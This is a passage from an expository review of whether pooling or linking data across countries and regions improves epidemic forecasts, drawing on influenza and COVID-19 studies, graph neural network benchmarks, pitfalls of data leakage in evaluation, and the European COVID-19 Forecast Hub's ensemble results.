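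The results for starts and peaks are less reliable than the overall figures because they combine the seasons used for fitting with those used for testing. They also leave out 2020 to 2022. Aalto and colleagues defined these periods by the European average, so a "start" can fall well before or after the wave began in a particular country.

Links also helped when data were missing. After the researchers deleted 40% of the weekly counts at random, the network's error rose by 11.6%, compared with 15.1% for the isolated models.

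### Where the gain comes from

The small difference between the two linked versions suggests that forecasters can get most of the overall gain from a European average, without knowing which countries are connected.

Infected travellers account for less than 5% of the spread in almost every country. The exception is Luxembourg, where many workers commute from abroad. These figures are based on the number of travellers relative to the population, so they apply when all countries have similar infection levels. Travel accounts for a larger share in a country that the wave has not yet reached.

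When Aalto and colleagues stopped the network from influencing transmission rates, the model became markedly less accurate. A version with no infected travellers, but with each country's transmission rate pulled towards the European average, did about as well as the full network. Links therefore work mainly as partial pooling of current transmission rates. If a new strain or the start of winter raises transmission in many countries, the model raises its estimates for other countries before their own counts show the increase.

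Geography still helps at the start of waves, when it matters which countries are already affected. The detailed network's advantage over the isolated models was also larger in small countries and in those with much traffic from abroad, such as Austria and Slovakia. Accuracy fell slightly when the researchers gave every country the same total outside contact relative to its population, but the estimate of land traffic seems to matter little.

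The 28 isolated models share eight tuning parameters, chosen to minimise the total error over all countries. These parameters control, for example, how quickly the transmission rate returns to its fixed value and how much weight the filter gives new data. Only the estimates of infections, susceptible people and transmission are specific to each country. The isolated models therefore already benefit from pooling, and the 7% is the additional gain from links. Aalto and colleagues did not test models tuned separately for each country, so their study does not measure the gain from pooling the parameters. That gain may be substantial, since an earlier version of the isolated models was among the best in Europe's RespiCast hub in 2023–24.

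Pulling countries' estimated transmission rates towards each other might work less well for COVID-19. It helps if the rates change together, but governments introduced and lifted lockdowns at different times. If a country had just closed its schools, its estimate would be pulled towards the higher rates of countries that had not.

*Forecasting influenza in Europe using a metapopulation model* (Kramer, Pei and Shaman, 2020) linked 12 countries through air travel and commuting and used a similar filter on seasons from 2010 to 2018. The linked model fitted past data well but forecast no better than separate country models. Earlier work on American states had found that such links improved forecasts, especially of when outbreaks start.

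In the linked model of Kramer and colleagues, all 12 countries have the same transmission parameters, infectious period and duration of immunity, while each country's isolated model has its own. Any benefit from travel data therefore had to outweigh the bias from treating the countries as identical. Kramer and colleagues also stress that countries collect influenza data in different ways, which makes their counts hard to compare. Aalto and colleagues instead let each country keep its own transmission rate but pulled it towards the other countries' rates.

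### Travel between Dutch municipalities

For COVID-19, the most direct test of travel links covers a single country. Schoot Uiterkamp, Gösgens and colleagues (2022), in *The role of inter-regional mobility in forecasting SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, modelled the 355 municipalities of the Netherlands from July to December 2020. They added a compartment for people who have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on, and assumed that people who test positive do not travel.

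The model has one transmission rate for contacts within a municipality and another for contacts through travel. The expected number of new infections in municipality *i* is

*β*_loc × *S*ᵢ*I*ᵢ/*N*ᵢ + *β*_mob × Σⱼ (*S*ᵢ/*N*ᵢ)(*U*ⱼ/*N*ⱼ)(*M*ⱼᵢ + *M*ᵢⱼ),

where *U*ⱼ is the number of infectious people in municipality *j* who have not tested positive, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the number of people travelling from *i* to *j*. Adding both directions covers infectious visitors who come to *i* and residents of *i* who catch the virus elsewhere. The travel figures come from commuting data collected before the pandemic, which the researchers adjusted with Google's data on workplace visits. If the figures are too high by the same factor everywhere, a lower *β*_mob makes up for it, so only the pattern of travel matters.

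Schoot Uiterkamp and colleagues compared this model with the same model without travel. Both versions re-estimate their rates every day and use the same rates for all municipalities, so any difference in their forecasts comes from the travel links, not from pooling. Including travel lowered the average error of 14-day forecasts in 319 municipalities, almost 90% of the total. The improvement tended to be larger in municipalities with many incoming commuters relative to their population. Travel data also helped rank municipalities by their share of the country's new cases, which is useful for finding local outbreaks.

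The benefit of including travel disappeared when people stopped travelling. The model with travel fitted the data much better until the partial lockdown of 14 October, when the government strongly advised people to work from home. After further restrictions on 4 November, the forecasts with and without travel were practically equal. This makes sense because the model's travel data cover only commuting.

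Both versions generally lost accuracy in the first week after restrictions changed and recovered it in the next. The model has to start each forecast seven days in the past, because it estimates how many people were incubating the virus from the cases reported in the following week. It then uses the average transmission rates of the week before that starting point. A forecast made on 11 August therefore used rates from 28 July to 3 August and missed the effect of rules introduced on 6 August. The forecast made on 21 October, a week after the partial lockdown began, had large errors in many municipalities, while the one made on 11 November was fairly accurate.

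Errors also tended to be higher in municipalities on the German and Belgian borders than in their neighbours. The municipality containing Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had the twelfth-highest error. The model leaves out foreign travel, so these errors are indirect evidence that links between countries mattered too, but they don't show that adding those links would have improved the forecasts.

### How a graph neural network uses links

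A graph neural network represents each country or region as a node and each link between two regions as an edge, usually with a weight. It learns from past data how infections travel along the links, whereas in a compartment model the forecaster specifies this.

Each node starts with a list of numbers, such as the region's daily cases over the past week. In one round of message passing, every node replaces its list with a weighted sum of its own list and those of its neighbours. The network then multiplies the result by learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function. In symbols,

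*H*_new = *f*(*A* × *H* × *W*),

where *H* contains the nodes' lists, *A* the edge weights and *W* the learned weights. Suppose a region has 20 cases and its two neighbours have 100 and 200, and that the edge weights are 0.80 for the region itself and 0.15 and 0.05 for the neighbours. The sum is 16 + 15 + 10 = 41, so more than half of the signal comes from outside. A second round brings in the neighbours of neighbours.

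The learned weights *W* are the same for every node, so a graph neural network is also a pooled model.

The links between regions can be taken from borders or travel data, or the network can learn their weights, for instance from how similar the recent curves of two regions are. Learned links can change over time and need no travel data, but they reflect whatever improves the fit, so two distant regions with similar waves may get a strong link although hardly anyone travels between them.

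### An early test in four European countries

In *Transfer Graph Neural Networks for Pandemic Forecasting*, Panagopoulos, Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis (2020) linked regions using Facebook data on how many people moved between them each day. They forecast daily cases in 350 regions of England, France, Italy and Spain during the first wave, up to 12 May 2020, starting when each country had only about two weeks of data.

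They tried two ways of using data from other countries. One pooled the data from all four countries. The other, called transfer learning, used the other three countries to find starting weights that adapt quickly to a new country, then trained the network on the target country. The table shows average errors in cases per region for forecasts up to seven days ahead.

| Model | England | France | Italy | Spain |
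|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of recent days | 7.34 | 6.40 | 16.81 | 36.06 |
| LSTM without links | 8.97 | 8.13 | 23.17 | 49.89 |
| Graph network, one country | 6.86 | 5.99 | 15.47 | 38.51 |
| Graph network, simple pooling | 12.30 | 9.21 | 23.44 | 52.29 |
| Graph network, transfer learning | 6.33 | 5.90 | 14.61 | 31.55 |

Simple pooling raised the graph network's error by 36% to 79%, while transfer learning lowered it by 2% to 18%. Pooling had the opposite effect for Cyprus. One possible reason is that Panagopoulos and colleagues trained on squared errors in raw case counts, so the regions with the largest outbreaks dominated the fit. Another is that mobility, testing and lockdown dates differed between the four countries. Transfer learning, like partial pooling, allows for such differences.

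The table does not show how much the mobility links contributed, because the researchers did not test their network without them. The LSTM has no links, but it is a weak comparison because it also has a different structure and did worse than the average of recent days. The transfer model also seems to have learned from the other countries' records up to 12 May, which nobody had when the first forecasts were due.

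Later models combined both approaches. *Metapopulation Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes a compartment model for Japan's 47 prefectures in which a graph neural network estimates the transmission rates and the links between prefectures. The paper reports that this model forecast better than three classes of competing models, especially when cases rose to unprecedented levels.

### Removing the graph

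*EARTH* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts with links between regions that share a border or have similar past case curves. As the epidemic develops, it learns a new set of links and weights the border link against the learned link for each pair of regions. A neural version of the compartment equations then models the spread of infection along these links.

On Australian COVID-19 data, EARTH had the lowest error of 14 models. For forecasts five steps ahead, its root mean squared error was 157, compared with 204 for the next best model. The researchers then removed parts of the model to see what each contributed.

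| Version of EARTH | 5 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 157 | 178 |
| Without the links that change over time | 228 | 290 |
| Every region linked to every other | 192 | 195 |
| Compartment equations with given links only | 179 | 185 |

The results do not show what the graph as a whole adds, because no version removes all the links and keeps everything else. Removing the changing links raised the error by 45% and 63%, which suggests that they matter a great deal. But the version in the last row, which keeps only the compartment equations and border links, also has no learned links, and its error was only 14% and 4% above the full model's. Wan and colleagues did not compare EARTH with a baseline that repeats the last value.

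Other developers report similar tests. In *Computation for Epidemic Prediction with Graph Neural Network by Model Combination* (2025), removing the learned links clearly increased the error on Australian data. In *Prior Knowledge-enhanced Spatio-temporal Epidemic Forecasting* (2026), weighting links by case counts reduced the error by 8.3% on influenza data, but the largest reduction on COVID-19 data, 5.6%, came from another component. A common weakness of such tests is that developers tune the full model before removing a part, which may leave the remaining parts poorly adjusted to each other.

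In *SpatialEpiBench*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) independently compared 11 models that use links, including EARTH. Ten of their 11 data sets come from the COVID-19 period and cover cases, deaths, hospital admissions and doctor visits in regions of the United States, Canada and Australia. They retrained every model every eight time steps on the latest 100 observations. They linked regions that share a border, though several of the models also learn their own links.

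More than half of each model's forecasts were less accurate than repeating the last value. Almost no model beat this method even during outbreaks, when the last value should be a poor guide. The table shows additional tests on COVID-19 cases, with the best model that uses borders in the last column. Errors are comparable only within a row.

| Regions | Last value repeated | Simple model without links | Best model with border links |
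|---|---|---|---|
| 51 US states, including Washington DC | 0.792 | 0.812 | 0.859 |
| 295 US hospital regions | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.845 |
| 20 Italian regions | 0.646 | 0.656 | 0.919 |

The links were no more useful for smaller regions, even though people travel more between them. Pooled training did not make these networks competitive either. On the Italian data, a separate ARIMA model for each region had a much lower error than the best network with links. A hundred observations are few for a neural network, even with many regions, but doubling the training history did not change which model ranked first in any of the five data sets that Lyu and colleagues checked.

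Lyu and colleagues then asked whether a better design could make use of borders. They told TusoAI, an AI system that writes and tests model code, to exploit the links between regions. Using influenza data, it tried more than 250 ways of representing those links in 24 hours. The resulting model beat the last-value baseline on six of the 11 data sets. When the researchers removed every part that used the links, the model kept much of its advantage, and in many cases its forecasts improved.

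The version without a graph was still a pooled model, because it used the same time-related parameters for every region, along with that region's own history. On hospital admissions for respiratory syncytial virus in parts of 14 American states, its error was 0.687, compared with 0.753 for the best model with border links and 0.988 for repeating the last value. Pooled training and better use of each region's own past explain this model's gain better than the graph does. How much each of the two contributes is unknown, because Lyu and colleagues did not train the same model separately for each region.

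The benchmark used no travel data, so a network with good mobility data might do better, as the Dutch compartment model did before the autumn restrictions. A graph network had the lowest error on influenza-like illness, and Lyu and colleagues conclude only that links give no consistent advantage. All their data sets connect regions within a single country, so they did not test links between countries.

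## What real-time forecasts and fair tests show

Few of the linked models that Lyu and colleagues tested beat a forecast that repeats the last value, although EARTH had beaten 13 competitors in its developers' own test. The design of a test can matter as much as the model, especially for pooled models, because information about the future can get into their training data in more ways.

### What a fair comparison needs

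A test from a single date shows only how a model did in one phase of the epidemic. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes the usual remedy, a rolling origin, in which the forecaster repeatedly moves the forecast date forward and makes a new forecast from the data available up to then. Users of ARIMA normally refit the model at every date, while users of machine learning often feed in the new data and retrain only occasionally. Unless both follow the same schedule, a comparison partly measures how recently each model was refitted. Four-week forecasts made every week also overlap, so a year of 52 forecast dates covers only 13 separate four-week periods.

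A fair test should use the data as they stood on each forecast date. Suppose a country has 1,000 cases in each of two weeks, but late reports are still missing from the second week, so the database shows 900. Extending the apparent weekly growth rate of −0.105 for four more weeks gives a forecast of about 590 cases in the fourth week. With the final figures, the same method predicts 1,000. A spatially linked model also uses incomplete counts from other countries, so a test on final data may overstate its accuracy more than that of a separate country model.

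For a fair comparison, models must also forecast the same targets. If one model covers only an easy country and scores 50, while another scores 60 there and 200 in a harder country, their average scores are 50 and 130. The first model looks far better, but its score is only 17% lower in the country they share. Sherratt and colleagues therefore compared each pair of models only on the weeks and countries that both had forecast. They then combined each model's score ratios into one figure and divided it by the baseline model's figure.

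Forecasters should choose a model's settings before they see the test period. If ten versions of a model are equally good and chance moves each one's test error by about 5%, the best of the ten will on average look nearly 8% better than it is. The 14-day window in the Cyprus experiment has this problem because Komodromos and colleagues chose it by its test errors. One safeguard is to fix the rules in advance. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* announced its scoring criteria before collecting ten weeks of forecasts during the second wave.

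Finally, errors in different countries are not independent, because a single event, such as the arrival of Omicron, can favour the same model almost everywhere. If a pooled and a separate model were equally good and countries were independent, the pooled model would have the lower error in at least 24 of 32 countries about once in 290 tests. If the difference between the two equally good models' errors were normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two countries, this would happen in 27% of tests.

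One way to allow for this is to average the difference over all countries on each date and treat the dates, not the countries, as repeated observations. Neighbouring dates are still correlated, and two years of forecasts contain only a few waves. Sherratt and colleagues did not report a formal significance test for the European forecasts because it was unclear how best to run one across many models.

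### Leaks peculiar to pooled models

To test a separate country model, a forecaster has to cut only one series at the forecast date. For a pooled model, the forecaster has to cut every country's series at that date, and it is easy to cut only the target country's by mistake.

A simple example shows how large the false gain can be. Suppose weekly growth in each of 32 countries is the sum of a shock common to all of them and a shock specific to that country, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 and neither predictable from past data. The best possible forecast is then the long-run average, with a typical error of 0.28. Now suppose a forecaster holds out the last ten weeks of one country and trains a pooled model on the complete series of the other 31, with the calendar week as an input. The model can learn the average growth in those 31 countries for each test week, which reveals the common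 shock almost exactly and reduces the error to 0.20.

The pooled model appears to beat the separate one by 28%. In real use the gain would be zero, because it depends on next week's counts from 31 other countries, which nobody would have. Leaving out the calendar week reduces this leak of future data but may not eliminate it, because a flexible model can identify the period from the pattern of counts in the preceding weeks. Aligning countries by the stage of their outbreak carries the same risk, because day 60 of one outbreak can fall months after day 60 of another.

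Scaling can also leak future information into a forecast. If a forecaster divides each country's counts by the highest value in its whole record, a country with 10,000 weekly cases in November 2021 and an Omicron peak of 50,000 has a scaled value of 0.2 that November. A model that has seen other countries' waves turn at values near 1 will correctly forecast a long rise, but only because the scale uses a peak that had not yet happened. Computing the scale only from data up to the forecast date avoids this. Choosing which countries to pool can cause the same problem if the forecaster picks those whose curves matched the target's over the entire period, because that choice also uses data from after the forecast date.

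The M4 forecasting competition shows how hard such faults are to trace. In *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition*, Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues (2020) describe their entry for its 4,227 daily series, which the organisers had released without dates. For each series, their program searched all the others for a 14-day stretch that matched its last 14 days almost perfectly, and used the values that followed as the forecast. The version they submitted contained two bugs. After the competition they ran a corrected version, which found a match for 12% of the series. It lowered the error for the whole set from 0.995 to 0.903, relative to repeating the last value.

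After the organisers published the dates, Ingel and colleagues found that 26% of the matches used data from the future. Allowing only past data raised the error to 0.917, so most of the improvement remained. They suspect that duplicated stretches and wrong starting dates explain much of the remaining improvement. An epidemic forecaster who matches curves across countries would face a similar problem if two national databases copied from the same source, or if one country's counts had the wrong dates.

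### The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Teams that submit forecasts before the outcome is known cannot use it to make them. The largest collection of such forecasts for European countries is the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, funded by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC). From March 2021, the hub invited any team to send weekly forecasts of reported cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead for 32 countries (the members of the European Union and the European Free Trade Association, plus the United Kingdom). Teams could give 23 quantiles for each of the 256 weekly targets. The hub combined the submissions into an ensemble by taking the mean of each quantile, and from 26 July 2021 the median.

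Sherratt and colleagues evaluated 29 of the 48 models submitted in the first year, up to 7 March 2022. They divided each model's weighted interval score by the baseline's. The median result for individual models was 1.04, so the typical model did slightly worse than the baseline. The ensemble's median was 0.71. The ensemble did better than 83% of the individual scores for cases and 91% for deaths.

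Relative to the baseline, the ensemble's forecasts worsened more with the horizon for cases than for deaths. Its median relative score rose from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead for cases, but only from 0.69 to 0.76 for deaths. The intervals for cases had about the right coverage one week ahead but were too narrow at longer horizons, while the 95% intervals for deaths had about the right coverage at every horizon.

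Deaths are easier to forecast than cases partly because they come later. The delay between infection and death varies a lot from person to person, so the deaths from a sudden spike in infections are spread over many weeks. Authorities corrected their death counts less often than their case counts, and vaccination changed the trend in deaths only gradually. Sherratt and colleagues advise users to give more weight to forecasts of deaths than to forecasts of cases beyond two weeks. For the same reason, success in forecasting deaths a month ahead isn't evidence that a method can forecast cases that far ahead.

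The hub's successor for winter respiratory illness, RespiCast, covers 26 countries. According to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025), its ensemble beat the baseline and the individual models in most countries during the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. Its intervals were also somewhat too narrow.

### Models for one country and models for many

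In the United States, nearly every team forecasts for all 50 states, which leaves no local specialists to compare with them. In the European hub, roughly half the forecasters covered all or most countries and the other half covered only a few, according to *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022).

This allowed Sherratt, Grah and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy*, to ask whether specialists did better. On the logarithmic scale, they scored 181,851 forecasts from 47 models, made between 8 March 2021 and 10 March 2023. They then fitted a generalised additive mixed model, a regression that can include smooth curves and a separate level for each forecasting model. In outline, it explains each score as

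score = one location or several + type of model + country over time + epidemic phase + horizon + individual forecasting model + remainder.

After this adjustment, there was little systematic difference between types of model, such as statistical models and those that simulate transmission. Models for a single location did slightly better than models for several, which the researchers call a weak signal. They also note that much of the variation in performance remained unexplained and that there were few independent models.

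The advantage had looked larger in the same group's earlier draft, *Relating forecast performance to methodology*, which compared 39 models of deaths over 104 weeks. Models for only one or two countries appeared to do better on average, and more consistently, than models for many. But in notes published with the draft, the researchers reported that their adjusted model showed no effect. A later draft, which covered 47 models and both cases and deaths, again found an advantage for single-country models, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

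Among other things, adjustment removes differences in difficulty. A specialist team forecasts for one country, perhaps only in some months, and its score depends on how predictable the epidemic was in that place and period. The terms for country, time, phase and horizon compare each score with what was normal for that kind of target.

The term for the individual model matters even more. All the forecasts from one team share its strengths and faults, so thousands of them provide only one example of a specialist or a generalist. Say there are 20 specialists and 27 generalists, and average scores vary between models by about 30%. The standard error of the difference between the groups would then be about 9 percentage points, so a true advantage of 10% would be hard to tell from chance. In a regression that treats all 181,851 forecasts as independent, the standard error would be below one point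 and almost any difference would appear significant.

The researchers' notes give an example of how much this term matters. When they left it out, the difference between single-country and multi-country models had a p-value of 0.02, which people usually take as evidence of a real effect. That analysis included forecasts made around anomalous data, such as weeks that the authorities later revised heavily. When they excluded those forecasts, which made up about 11% of the scores, the p-value was 0.39.

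The group deliberately put the anomalies back because a team that knows its own country's reporting may foresee a backlog or a correction, and removing those weeks would hide that skill. The change in the p-value is consistent with this idea but is weak evidence for it, because leaving out the term for individual models makes both p-values too small.

### Why this does not settle the question of pooling

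The number of countries a team covers does not show whether its model shares information between them. A team can fit a separate model for each of 32 countries and submit them all under one name, and that entry counts as a multi-location model in the classification used for the European hub.

MUNI-ARIMA was probably fitted separately to each country, since ARIMA normally describes one series at a time. *Trend estimation and short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases and deaths worldwide* (2021) lists it among five entries that covered all 31 countries in its comparison. The paper's own method also covers many countries, but its forecasts simply extend an estimated trend.

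The same entry shows that a model built for one country is not always the most accurate. SUIHTER is a compartment model built for Italy alone. *Modelling the COVID-19 epidemic and the vaccination campaign in Italy* (2021) reports that its one-week forecasts beat the hub's ensemble for both cases and deaths. It ranked second among 24 models for Italian cases, behind MUNI-ARIMA, and second for deaths, behind LANL-GrowthRate.

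Conversely, a team that forecasts only for Cyprus would count as a specialist even if it trained its model on 46 countries, as Komodromos and colleagues did. Comparing specialists with generalists therefore doesn't measure how much pooling helps or hurts.

A specialist team may also forecast better because it knows its country well, rather than because its model has separate parameters for that country. A team with four hours a week can spend all of them on one country, or seven and a half minutes on each of 32. Specialists may know about a coming school holiday, a change in testing rules or a database that stopped updating at the weekend. This knowledge would help a pooled model just as much if its developers had time to use it.

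Specialists are also spread unevenly across countries. Germany had one-week forecasts from 29 models, while Liechtenstein had four-week forecasts from only 12. Countries with many local teams probably also have good data and long experience with modelling, the conditions in which separate models are least likely to overfit. The hub's results are much less informative about small countries with poor records, where a multi-country model may provide the only forecast.

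The hub's results are compatible with the experiments in which pooling did better, because the hub compared whole teams, which differed in method, effort, data and skill, while each experiment changed only one thing. In the Cyprus experiment, the same algorithm forecast the same country with and without foreign data. In the 28-country study of influenza-like illness, the researchers switched the links on and off within one model.

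Timing also matters, because by March 2021 most countries had about a year of counts. With that much data, partial pooling is barely more accurate than a separate model in the simple case of estimating average growth, and the difference would be too small to notice among the results of 47 teams. Pooling helped more in Cyprus because the models there had to estimate far more than one growth rate.

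Pooled models can do well in real time, at least within one country. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* lists UMASS-ar6_pooled, an autoregressive model whose name indicates pooled parameters, among the best individual models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where teams forecast hospital admissions for 52 states and territories. American states share a reporting system to a greater degree than European countries do, and hospital admissions depend less on how many people get tested than case counts do.

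RespiCast now offers a cleaner test for pretrained models. ECDC lists Chronos-2 among the models contributing to RespiCast, along with a local trend model with a Kalman filter from the Dutch public health institute. Chronos-2 cannot have seen next month's counts, so its scores there are free of the data leakage that affects tests on old COVID-19 series. To test pooling directly, teams would also need to submit the same model in two versions, one fitted to each country separately and one fitted to all countries together.

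### Combining forecasts instead of choosing one

A health ministry can use several models at once without waiting for that answer. If *k* models are equally good and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, the error of their average is √[(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*] times that of a single model. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging two models reduces the error by 13%, four by 21% and eight by 25%. At that correlation, averaging more models can't reduce the error by more than 29%.

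Real forecasts follow a similar pattern. Becker and colleagues built ensembles from the hub's forecasts for Germany, Poland, Czechia, the United Kingdom and France from March 2021 to March 2022, using every combination of available models with enough overlapping forecast dates. The largest improvements mostly came as ensembles grew from two to four models. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more beat the baseline. Larger ensembles also varied less in quality, so the choice of models mattered less.

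On each date, they then selected the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks, and combined them with equal weights or with more weight on the better ones. Neither method gave a consistent advantage over the median of all models. In hindsight, some small ensembles beat the full one, but recent scores did not predict which ones would. Becker and colleagues suggest that a model's past performance may be a poor guide to its future performance because the epidemic keeps changing.

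This is the same trade-off between noise and bias. Choosing the best approach for each country from its recent scores relies on a short, noisy record. Equal weights don't reflect real differences between models, but they don't have to be estimated. Becker and colleagues advise organisers to collect about four to six models and take the unweighted median.

The median matters because a few teams occasionally submit wild forecasts. Sherratt and colleagues compared ways of combining the hub's first year of forecasts. The table shows the average score relative to the baseline; lower scores are better.

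| Target and method | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, mean of all models | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Cases, median of all models | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Deaths, mean of all models | 1.81 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 0.84 |
| Deaths, median of all models | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

For deaths one week ahead, the mean of the models' forecasts was almost twice as bad as repeating the last value, while the median was much better than repeating it. But with only two models, the median equals the mean, so it offers no extra protection.

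It is less certain whether an ensemble gains from mixing separate, pooled and linked models. Becker and colleagues found no clear benefit from diversity, but they grouped models by whether they used statistical methods or simulated transmission, not by whether they shared data between countries. Their sample also contained no near-identical models. Medeiros and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Averaging their latecomer method with each country's own ARIMA model gave better forecasts than either did alone.

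Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, argue that organisers should prioritise models whose errors are independent. The arithmetic supports this. Adding a second, equally good model whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first reduces the error by only 2.5%, whereas adding one that is 20% worse but has a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by 11%. Bosse (2024) likewise found that adding forecasts to an ensemble generally helped, even when the new forecast was worse than the existing ensemble.

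Separate ARIMA models for each country and a pooled network make different errors when one country departs from the rest, so combining them is reasonable. But both are fitted to past counts, so both will miss a new variant that has not yet shown up in any country's data. Averaging their forecasts does not reduce an error they share, and it can make the combined forecast look more certain than it is.
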